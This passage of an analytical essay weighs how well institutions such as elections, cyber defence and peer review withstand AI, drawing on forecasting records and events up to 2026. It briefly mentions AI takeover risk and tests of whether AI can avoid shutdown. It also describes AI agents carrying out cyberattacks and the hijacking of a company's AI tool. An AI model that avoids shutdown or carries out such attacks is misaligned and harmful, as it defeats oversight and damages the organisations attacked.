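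Tinsley wrote in 2023 that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses that organisations could have learned from. A record that lists only disasters leaves out these warnings. A hospital may have restored its files after a ransomware attack because its staff had practised doing so, or because a backup drive had been left unplugged by accident. Both count as recoveries, but only the practised one is a good reason to expect the hospital to recover again.

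### Institutional failures without witnesses

Anthropic selection could hide only failures that would have left nobody to notice them. When a bank collapses or a government falls, many people survive to describe it. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic left mortality figures, which researchers later compared with those for COVID-19. People also survive in the speculative account of the Toba eruption, though they could not have kept written records.

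Databases may still omit failures that leave survivors, such as the collapse of short-lived states that left few traces. This ordinary survivorship bias is a much more common problem when judging how courts, banks or health services will cope with AI, and better archives can reduce it.

The exceptions are failures to prevent extinction, which could come from an unusually severe nuclear war, an engineered disease or, as some researchers fear, an AI takeover. If Thomas is right, survival so far is evidence about these risks too, but only for the time people have been exposed to them. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are good evidence that natural extinction is unlikely in any given century, but not that we will survive a weapon nobody could build until five years ago. Even if such a weapon had a 10% chance of killing everyone each year, humanity would have a 59% chance of surviving the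 first five.

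## Past technological revolutions as a guide to AI

Steam power, electricity and computers each changed how most people worked. They destroyed jobs and disrupted established firms, but the societies that adopted them survived. People who say that institutions will cope with AI often have this record in mind.

### Why the change might be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They claim that AI will affect society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people can and should keep control of it as a tool. They count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the Industrial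 Revolution.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps in technological change. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use, often along with changes in firms, customs and laws. Faster invention does little to speed up the later steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if its abilities keep growing quickly.

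For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring and training. Steam was also slow to raise productivity. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. If such industries make up 5% of an economy and their productivity grows by 4% a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to overall growth.

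Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Organisations have reason to be cautious. A tool for predicting sepsis, from the health software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs during testing was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it identified were ones doctors had already spotted.

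They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. That exceeded the 4% most forecasters had expected, but most work was still done without AI.

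This argument concerns what happens after invention, so a laboratory breakthrough would not refute it, and it is hard to test quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the prediction of slow diffusion outright. Members of that group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year.

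### Resilience as something to build

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience a policy goal, but they don't argue that institutions will cope with AI because they have coped before. They use Marchant and Stevens's definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm while preserving its core values and functions.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach partly because they distrust forecasts of AI catastrophe. They think AI risk has neither a useful reference class, like the accident records insurers use to price car insurance, nor a precise model, like the rules poker players use to calculate odds. They therefore favour measures that would help in many futures, such as early-warning systems, technical expertise in government, and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because many users would then depend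 on the same systems, and a leak or a cheaper training method could undo the protection.

Past technological revolutions also show that resilience takes work. American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers cut corners on safety for decades before regulation made them bear the costs. Social media is a less encouraging case because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators have been slow to act. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, add that society's adjustment to the internet was neither smooth nor painless. They call the American government's resilience policies "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the AI debate support.

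The history of electrification is some guide to how fast AI will change jobs, because an employer has to reorganise its work before AI can replace many of its staff. It is a poor guide to how fast attacks that use AI will increase, since an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any such change.

### Who benefited from British industrialisation

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and main institutions such as Parliament, the courts and the Bank of England kept working throughout. But many people who lived through the change gained little from it.

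Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then caught up, growing by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker grew by 90%. A child who started work in 1790 could have worked for fifty years before wages began to catch up. Allen used Charles Feinstein's wage figures, but Gregory Clark's show larger early gains, so economic historians still disagree about how long ordinary workers waited for their wages to catch up.

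Averages also don't show what happened to people whose trade disappeared. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that Britain had about 240,000 cotton hand-loom weavers in 1820 and about 43,000 in 1850. Power looms could do the same work more cheaply, and the weavers' pay collapsed long before the last of them left the trade.

Health in the cities seems to have worsened. In *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998), Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, compared with a national figure of about 41. City life expectancy did not pass its 1820s level until the 1870s. Industry may not have caused all of this decline. In *Urbanization and Mortality in Britain* (2020), Romola Davenport found that deaths of young children also rose in the 1830s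 in places with little industry, when scarlet fever had become more deadly.

British institutions responded slowly to industrialization. Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Parliament limited the hours of mill apprentices in 1802 but provided no effective enforcement. It did not create a professional factory inspectorate until 1833, 62 years after Cromford. Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade, had no member of Parliament of its own for most of that time, which may help explain the delay. The first national Public Health Act followed in 1848, and a much stronger one in 1875.

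One can therefore agree that AI is a normal technology and still expect it to make many people's lives worse for a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, citing the harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality of the Industrial Revolution as precedents for what AI might bring.

But the harm from industrialisation is easy to overstate. The share of Britain's population working in factories by 1840 was far smaller than the third or more that some accounts give. Textile mills, which employed most factory workers, had a little over 400,000 in a population of more than 18 million. About two-fifths of British workers had jobs in industry, but most of them worked in homes, workshops or mines, or on building sites. Average wages also rose slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that industrialisation harmed the great majority. England's population nearly doubled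 between 1801 and 1851, and without industry so many extra people might have been poorer still.

Whether Britain counts as resilient depends on what one wanted to survive.

| Test | Result in Britain before about 1850 |
|---|---|
| The state and the courts kept working | Yes |
| Average real wages did not fall | Yes, but gains were small on Allen's figures |
| Wages kept up with output per worker | No |
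| People in large cities lived as long as before | No |
| Hand-loom weavers kept their livelihoods | Mostly not |

The first row offers some comfort to someone asking whether the British state will survive AI, but the last row matters more to a translator whose clients have switched to AI. Marchant and Stevens's definition allows both readings because it depends on which values and functions one treats as core.

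Britain is also a favourable example. Spinners and weavers in Bengal lost much of their market to British mills without gaining a comparable industry of their own. A record drawn from the countries that adopted a technology first can leave out people elsewhere whom it harmed.

### Electricity, industrialisation or a new species

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute their comparison of AI to past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they infer that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. Effects could arrive gradually at first and then speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor assume the similarity by default, "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". This assumption is reasonable for predicting how long a hospital will take to buy and learn to use new software, but less helpful for predicting what happens if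 AI systems can eventually do that work for the hospital.

Even the Industrial Revolution may be too small a comparison for AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work. If machines took over that work too, it is unclear what people would do next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. People will keep those jobs only as long as they do them better or more cheaply than other AI systems. If people lose those jobs, they may also lose some of their power over employers and governments, a danger known as gradual disempowerment.

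A third comparison is with the arrival of a more capable species. Neanderthals had survived several ice ages before *Homo sapiens* spread into Europe, but disappeared within a few thousand years of that spread. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this comparison because they think power matters more than intelligence. They argue that people have become far more powerful through their tools, with little change in their biology, and that AI can be another such tool. The AI Futures Project disagrees. It expects AI systems that people could safely control only if they first gave them suitable goals.

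Each of these classes contains very few cases, so choosing a class largely determines the forecast. Applying Laplace's rule of succession to counts of bad outcomes, instead of years survived, shows how much the forecast depends on the class.

| Reference class | Cases | Bad outcomes | Chance of a bad outcome next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, electricity, the combustion engine, computers and the internet, judged by whether they destroyed the societies that adopted them | 5 | 0 | 14% |
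| Farming and industry, judged in the same way | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Farming and industry, judged by whether many people in the early generations were worse off | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*, judged by whether they died out after *Homo sapiens* spread | 3 | 3 | 80% |

None of these percentages is a serious forecast. The 14% reflects the small number of cases more than any real danger from another technology like electricity. The 75% includes farming as a bad case because early farmers in many regions were shorter and had worse teeth than the foragers before them, though farming also fed many more people. Adding vaccination and modern sanitation, which helped people almost at once, would lower it to 50%. Researchers disagree about why the Neanderthals died out. Chimpanzees are still alive, though their survival now depends heavily on what people do to their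 forests.

Narrower comparisons, such as of how long regulators took to respond, can be more useful. After the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading may have contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices, regulators approved new trading pauses for individual shares within about five weeks. They already supervised the market, and the failure was obvious to everyone. By contrast, mill workers waited six decades for inspectors. AI harms that are sudden, visible and within an existing regulator's remit may therefore get a quick response even if others don't.

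### What employment data show so far

As of late 2026, AI has had no large effect on total employment. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a summary by the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Todd, who expects much faster AI progress than Kapoor and Narayanan do, agreed in October that there had been no large effects on employment or GDP.

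AI may already be hurting some groups of workers. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours.

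Both results can be right. An employer who expects AI to take over simple tasks may stop hiring beginners long before cutting the pay or hours of existing staff. Young workers could also have suffered for other reasons, such as higher interest rates and the reversal of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom. Either way, the total unemployment rate would barely change, because workers in their early twenties in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

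The stable employment totals are strong evidence against any forecast of mass unemployment by 2026. They are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because people with very different expectations for that decade all predicted stable employment for now. Suppose the chance of no large employment effect by late 2026 was 95% under the slow-diffusion view and 75% under a view that expects disruption around 2030. Someone who began with even odds between the two views should now give the slow-diffusion view a probability of 56%.

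Data from the occupations that use AI most would be a better test. Narayanan says that software engineers and AI researchers have had to think about how to adapt sooner than other workers have. If their employment holds up for several years while AI does much of their former work, that would support the idea that people move on to new tasks. If it falls, slow diffusion would only delay similar losses in other occupations.

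### How forecasters who rely on base rates have done

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

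A follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best question they found was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

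The sceptics put more weight on base rates, reasoning that catastrophes are rare and that the world usually changes slowly. But much of the disagreement was about timing, as the groups were much closer about the next thousand years. Over that period, the sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing a very bad outcome for humanity, and the worried group gave 40%.

So far, AI has progressed faster than either group in the 2022 tournament expected. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It did so in July 2025. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Across all the questions resolved by then, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

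Todd scored more recent forecasts and found the same tendency, as the table shows. The time horizon in the third row is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
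| Score on the LiveCodeBench Pro coding benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI researchers were also too cautious. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. According to Todd, it seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as was *AI 2027*. In a 2026 update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario,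 estimate that progress up to July 2026 was about 75% as fast as they had predicted.

These failures do not show that base rates are useless. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older trend, and that he often forecast something halfway between. Kahneman and Tversky similarly advised forecasters to move an estimate towards the average of past cases. In this case, the older trend was the wrong average to use. Extrapolating only from progress since 2024 would also have used past cases, and would have been more accurate.

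Todd made a second mistake, unrelated to the choice of cases. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year will therefore predict scores that are far too low in the middle of the curve.

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The errors in the table concern AI's abilities and AI companies' revenue. These errors are evidence about how fast the shock is approaching, but only indirect evidence about whether courts, employers or welfare systems will withstand it.

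How fast a technology spreads matters because institutions need time to respond. Suppose a technology spreads at a steady rate and a government needs 15 years to pass and enforce an effective law. If the technology takes 60 years to reach everyone, a quarter of the spread will happen before the law takes effect, compared with three-quarters if it takes 20 years. AI could shorten the 15 years by helping officials detect harm and draft rules, but only if governments adopt it quickly themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control as a warning, since it still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

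## AI-driven hacking, election fakes and floods of research papers, 2024–2026

Some institutions have had only months to respond to AI. Since 2024, election officials have dealt with fabricated recordings of candidates; companies and governments have faced hackers who use AI agents; and scientific conferences have received far more papers. All of them had faced similar problems before, so we can compare what their records suggested with what happened.

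### Fabricated candidates

People forged evidence in elections long before AI. Four days before the British general election of 1924, the *Daily Mail* published a letter in which a Soviet official appeared to urge British communists towards revolution. Historians think it was almost certainly a forgery. In 2019 somebody slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed drunk, and millions of people watched it. Elections in both countries carried on, which suggested they would also survive better fakes.

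Many experts expected worse in 2024, when countries with about half of the world's people held national elections. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because of AI.

An early test came that January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, ruled 18 days later that an existing law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. It later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. The commission could act quickly because it had enforced that law since the 1990s and only had to decide whether the law applied.

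In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections in a database kept by *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from their government. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor, and found it modest. If they are right, AI mostly gave campaigns a cheaper way to do what they could already do.

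Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached similar conclusions. In a September 2024 report on that summer's elections, they identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and 11 in the French and European Parliament campaigns combined, but found no evidence that these had changed any result. In a November report, they found no measurable effect on the American presidential election either, but warned that there was too little data to be sure.

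These counts include only identified fakes, so a recording that fooled everyone or circulated only in private message groups would be missing. This makes elections look more resilient than they were, because the fakes most likely to have done harm are the hardest to find. Labour also won the British election by such a wide margin that 16 fakes could hardly have changed who governed. Slovakia's election of September 2023 was closer. A fake recording of the liberal leader Michal Šimečka discussing vote-rigging spread two days before the vote, and his party lost by about five points, but nobody can tell how much the recording contributed.

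The US midterms of November 2026 were a harder test, because AI-generated audio and video had improved for two more years. Losing candidates generally conceded within a week, whereas many would probably have disputed the results if fakes had left large numbers of people unsure what had happened. These concessions are weak evidence, however, about whether fakes moved a few thousand votes in a close district.

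The adaptation also caused problems. About 20 American states had laws on political deepfakes by the end of 2024, but a federal judge blocked most of a California law because it restricted legitimate speech such as parody. The Turing researchers also found that some voters were unsure whether genuine material was real. Politicians can exploit that doubt, as Donald Trump did in August 2024 when he falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally.

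Deepfakes are also only one way AI might affect an election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a presidential candidate in conversations with American voters before the 2024 election. A chatbot that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of video advertisements in 2016 and 2020. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and many voters would not. Still, no earlier campaign could hold a long private argument with every voter, so the survival of elections through decades of forgeries is little evidence of how well they would withstand persuasion by chatbots.

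### Faster and cheaper attacks

Hospitals, companies and governments have dealt with hackers for decades, and officials mostly expected AI to lead to more of the same kinds of attacks. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals.

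In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. In late September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That was still the official position on 3 November, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it said had begun in September. The latest official evidence in early November would therefore have reassured people about a shock that had already begun.

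The attackers used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that guide a language model through a whole attack. Security testers originally developed such programs to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker named the target and asked for a way in. The AI agent found and exploited a well-known type of flaw within 90 minutes.

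The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The frameworks search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run, so they can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Many organisations with a clean record may have been vulnerable all along. Suppose a company has one serious flaw and attackers have a 1% chance of finding it each month. The company has a 55% chance of going five years without a breach. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the company has a 7% chance of going the next year without one.

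News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that the Japanese language used to make the country's companies difficult targets for foreign hackers, and that AI removed this obstacle. If so, the companies were safer before partly because attackers knew little Japanese. The explanation is plausible, but Britain also had a surge, without losing any such protection.

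Japan's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). It received 303 in September (Xinhua, *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April*, 2026), so the daily rate rose about fivefold in a month. The real total was probably higher, because these figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies.

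One attack on a shared supplier can affect many companies, however, so reports can outnumber attacks. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that an attack on a single customer-data service on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. A private survey found fewer than ten breaches a month at suppliers of online business services until the summer, and 52 in November. Japan's 830 reports could therefore represent far fewer than 830 separate failures of defence. The companies involved may have protected their own computers well and still lost their customers' data.

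### Whether good practice is enough

The NCSC believes that good security practice would prevent nearly every attack it has seen. The British government says that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its scheme of minimum protections, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims, though this may be partly because careful organisations are more likely to join the scheme.

Few organisations follow the advice. In the government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2023*, only 31% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, down from 43% in 2021. In the 2024 survey, about 3% said they adhered to Cyber Essentials. Most British businesses are very small, and large ones do better. But *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that companies still need to improve on the basics, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames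 years of "tech on the cheap". The centre's claim could therefore be correct and most businesses still be exposed.

A test published on 1 December casts some doubt on the claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many recommended practices. Unlike an earlier, weaker network, it had no deliberately built way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An older OpenAI model failed every time.

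AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and a configuration error gave the model more initial access than the designers intended. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* also points out that the network had no security team to notice the intruder and respond, which matters because current AI attacks are easy to detect. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

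Criminals in the autumn of 2026 mostly used weaker models that anyone can download, so the NCSC's claim about the attacks it had seen is compatible with the test. But the claim may soon be out of date, because the NCSC expects freely available models to reach a similar level during 2027. It now asks organisations to fix exposed systems within hours instead of days, and says that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably obsolete. A company's record from those years is evidence of how it handled weaker attackers.

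In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Hackers had also taken about $40 million in bitcoin from Binance in 2019, and the exchange covered that loss from an emergency fund. That recovery was evidence that Binance could absorb a loss of $40 million, which is less than 1% of the later one.

The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2026 theft. A Futurism report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in a November interview with *The Jerusalem Post* that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, Binance's long experience with hackers was relevant to most of the attack, but not to the part that ran through a tool it had recently adopted. Installing AI can therefore make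 an organisation's record a weaker guide to its resilience, even if attackers change nothing.

### What the response to hacking cost

Software makers responded quickly. The head of the NCSC said in November that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Customers have to change working systems to install each fix, and CyberScoop reports that widespread patching appears to have contributed to outages in the United States.

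Governments were slower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, reports that Japan's ruling party was speaking of a "state of emergency in cyber space" by 12 October. On 30 October the government was still promising a package of emergency measures. That is fast for a government, but breaches had multiplied in the meantime.

Victims also found it harder to get help. Sixteen security companies surveyed by Reuters reported increases in breaches of 30% to 100%, and some were turning away clients (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). Kobie adds that not every company in the industry agreed. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) describes how the Israeli firm Sygnia reached its limit on 29 October, when a client in Asia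 reported a breach. Security workers were also dealing with a stream of newly discovered flaws and false alarms (Sabin, 2026, *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*).

Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the brush. Organisations that replace their neglected systems may end up safer. As with the forests and firms in earlier sections, the organisations that survive could look resilient in 2030 partly because the weakest will have gone.

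### More papers than reviewers can read

Scientific conferences were used to growth before chatbots could write a passable paper. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,467 in 2020, and the conference coped by recruiting many more reviewers. In 2025 it received 21,575. Given that record, a doubling of submissions should not have troubled a well-run conference.

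The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, nevertheless changed its rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers. The conference publishes the list of submissions with the authors' names, and an author of each paper must explain it in a video. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. Even with the five-paper limit, the list contained 1,665 papers in November, compared with about 800 for previous editions.

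Doubling the number of papers doubles the reviewing work. With three reviewers per paper, 800 papers need 2,400 reviews and 1,665 need almost 5,000. NeurIPS could recruit reviewers from its own authors because more papers used to mean more researchers, but if the same researchers each write twice as many papers, the pool of potential reviewers doesn't grow.

The committee also cannot assume that the extra papers are worthless, since AI solved hundreds of important open problems in 2026. A reviewer has to judge whether a proof is correct and interesting, which takes much longer than rejecting obvious nonsense. Computer-checked proofs could reduce this work, but reviewers would still have to decide whether a correct theorem matters.

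Reviewers elsewhere have lost some of the signs of quality they used to rely on. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted language models then produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex writing had previously been a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it was a sign of a worse one. Editors who had learned to trust polished prose would now be misled by that experience.

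Suchak and colleagues (2025) studied papers that took a single health factor from a large public American survey and linked it to a single disease. Medical journals published about four such papers a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Many of the findings did not hold up after a standard correction for testing many possible links at once. Journal editors had accepted these papers, so peer review failed at its main task. The researchers suspected that people had used AI to mass-produce the papers, but could not prove it.

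Funding agencies and conferences have adapted in similar ways. After some applicants used AI to submit large numbers of proposals, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round, the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six a year from September 2025. Some reviewers have also used AI. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, judged 21% of the reviews for ICLR, another large AI conference, to be entirely AI-generated. Such reviews can keep a conference on schedule while nobody reads the papers closely, so meeting deadlines doesn't necessarily mean that its peer review still works.

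STOC acted within one annual cycle, which is quick for an academic body, but its rules have drawbacks. A professor with many students may reach the limit honestly. Publishing names removes the protection of anonymous review. In a 2017 experiment at another computer science conference, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin found that reviewers who could see names favoured famous authors and leading institutions. The videos take time to make and watch, and an author can read out an AI-written explanation. Live questions would test understanding better but take more resources.

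The effects extend beyond conferences to hiring. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand them. Universities had long used a list of papers as evidence of what somebody knows, and that evidence may never be as good again, even if STOC copes with its 1,665 submissions.

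### At what volume more becomes different

For a team that handles cyberattacks, more of a familiar stress becomes a new kind of stress when attacks arrive faster than the team can deal with them. Suppose a team works on one incident at a time and can finish ten a week on average, while incidents arrive at random and vary in length. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from report to resolution is

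1 ÷ (10 − incidents per week) weeks.

| Incidents per week | Average time to resolve one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 days |
| 8 | 3.5 days |
| 9 | 7 days |
| 9.5 | 14 days |
| 12 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by about two a week |

Going from five incidents a week to eight adds only about two days, but going from eight to 9.5 adds 10.5 days. Above ten, skill at resolving incidents is no longer enough for the team to cope. It has to recruit or choose whom to leave without help, and years of handling eight a week gave it no practice at either.

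The threshold therefore depends on how much spare capacity an institution had. A 30% rise, the low end of the Reuters survey, would take the team with eight incidents a week to 10.4, more than it can handle. A team with five would have 6.5 and would still resolve them in two days. Both teams could have had perfect records before the rise, and the busier one would have looked more efficient, like the tuned systems that do well until the pattern of threats changes.

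Organisations that rely on the same outside help can run out of it at the same time. A hospital that recovered from a cyberattack in 2023 may have done so because a security firm sent experts the same day. If 50 other clients need those experts in the week of the hospital's next attack, its earlier recovery is poor evidence of how it will cope.

High volume can also defeat a filter that relies on work being hard to produce. A long proof used to be evidence of months of work, and that difficulty limited how many doubtful proofs reached reviewers. Once AI can produce a plausible proof in an afternoon, that protection fails even for a conference with plenty of reviewers. Election fakes seem to be furthest from either threshold. Voters can watch only so many videos, so doubling the supply does not double the number they see, and any serious campaign could already afford convincing fakes. Private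 conversations with chatbots differ because they do not compete for space in a newspaper or a social media feed.

### Measuring readiness directly

An institution's record can go out of date quickly, so some researchers try to measure its capacities instead. The *International AI Safety Report* describes efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Simons and colleagues point to one reason the report gives, that no single organisation has enough incentive to pay for these efforts because the benefits spread so widely.

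The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, sorts its indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means to respond straight after a shock, such as incident-response teams and how quickly organisations install updates. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training programmes and security standards.

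The framework is a prototype, and Gandhi and colleagues call their choice of indicators "indicative only". For example, they suggest estimating the number of cybersecurity professionals from the number of people who use GitHub, a website for sharing code. That would count many programmers who have never dealt with an attack, and it would not show whether the experts were already busy. For biological risks, the researchers drew on the Global Health Security Index, whose country scores were a poor guide to COVID-19 deaths. For cyber risks, they found no index detailed enough to use.

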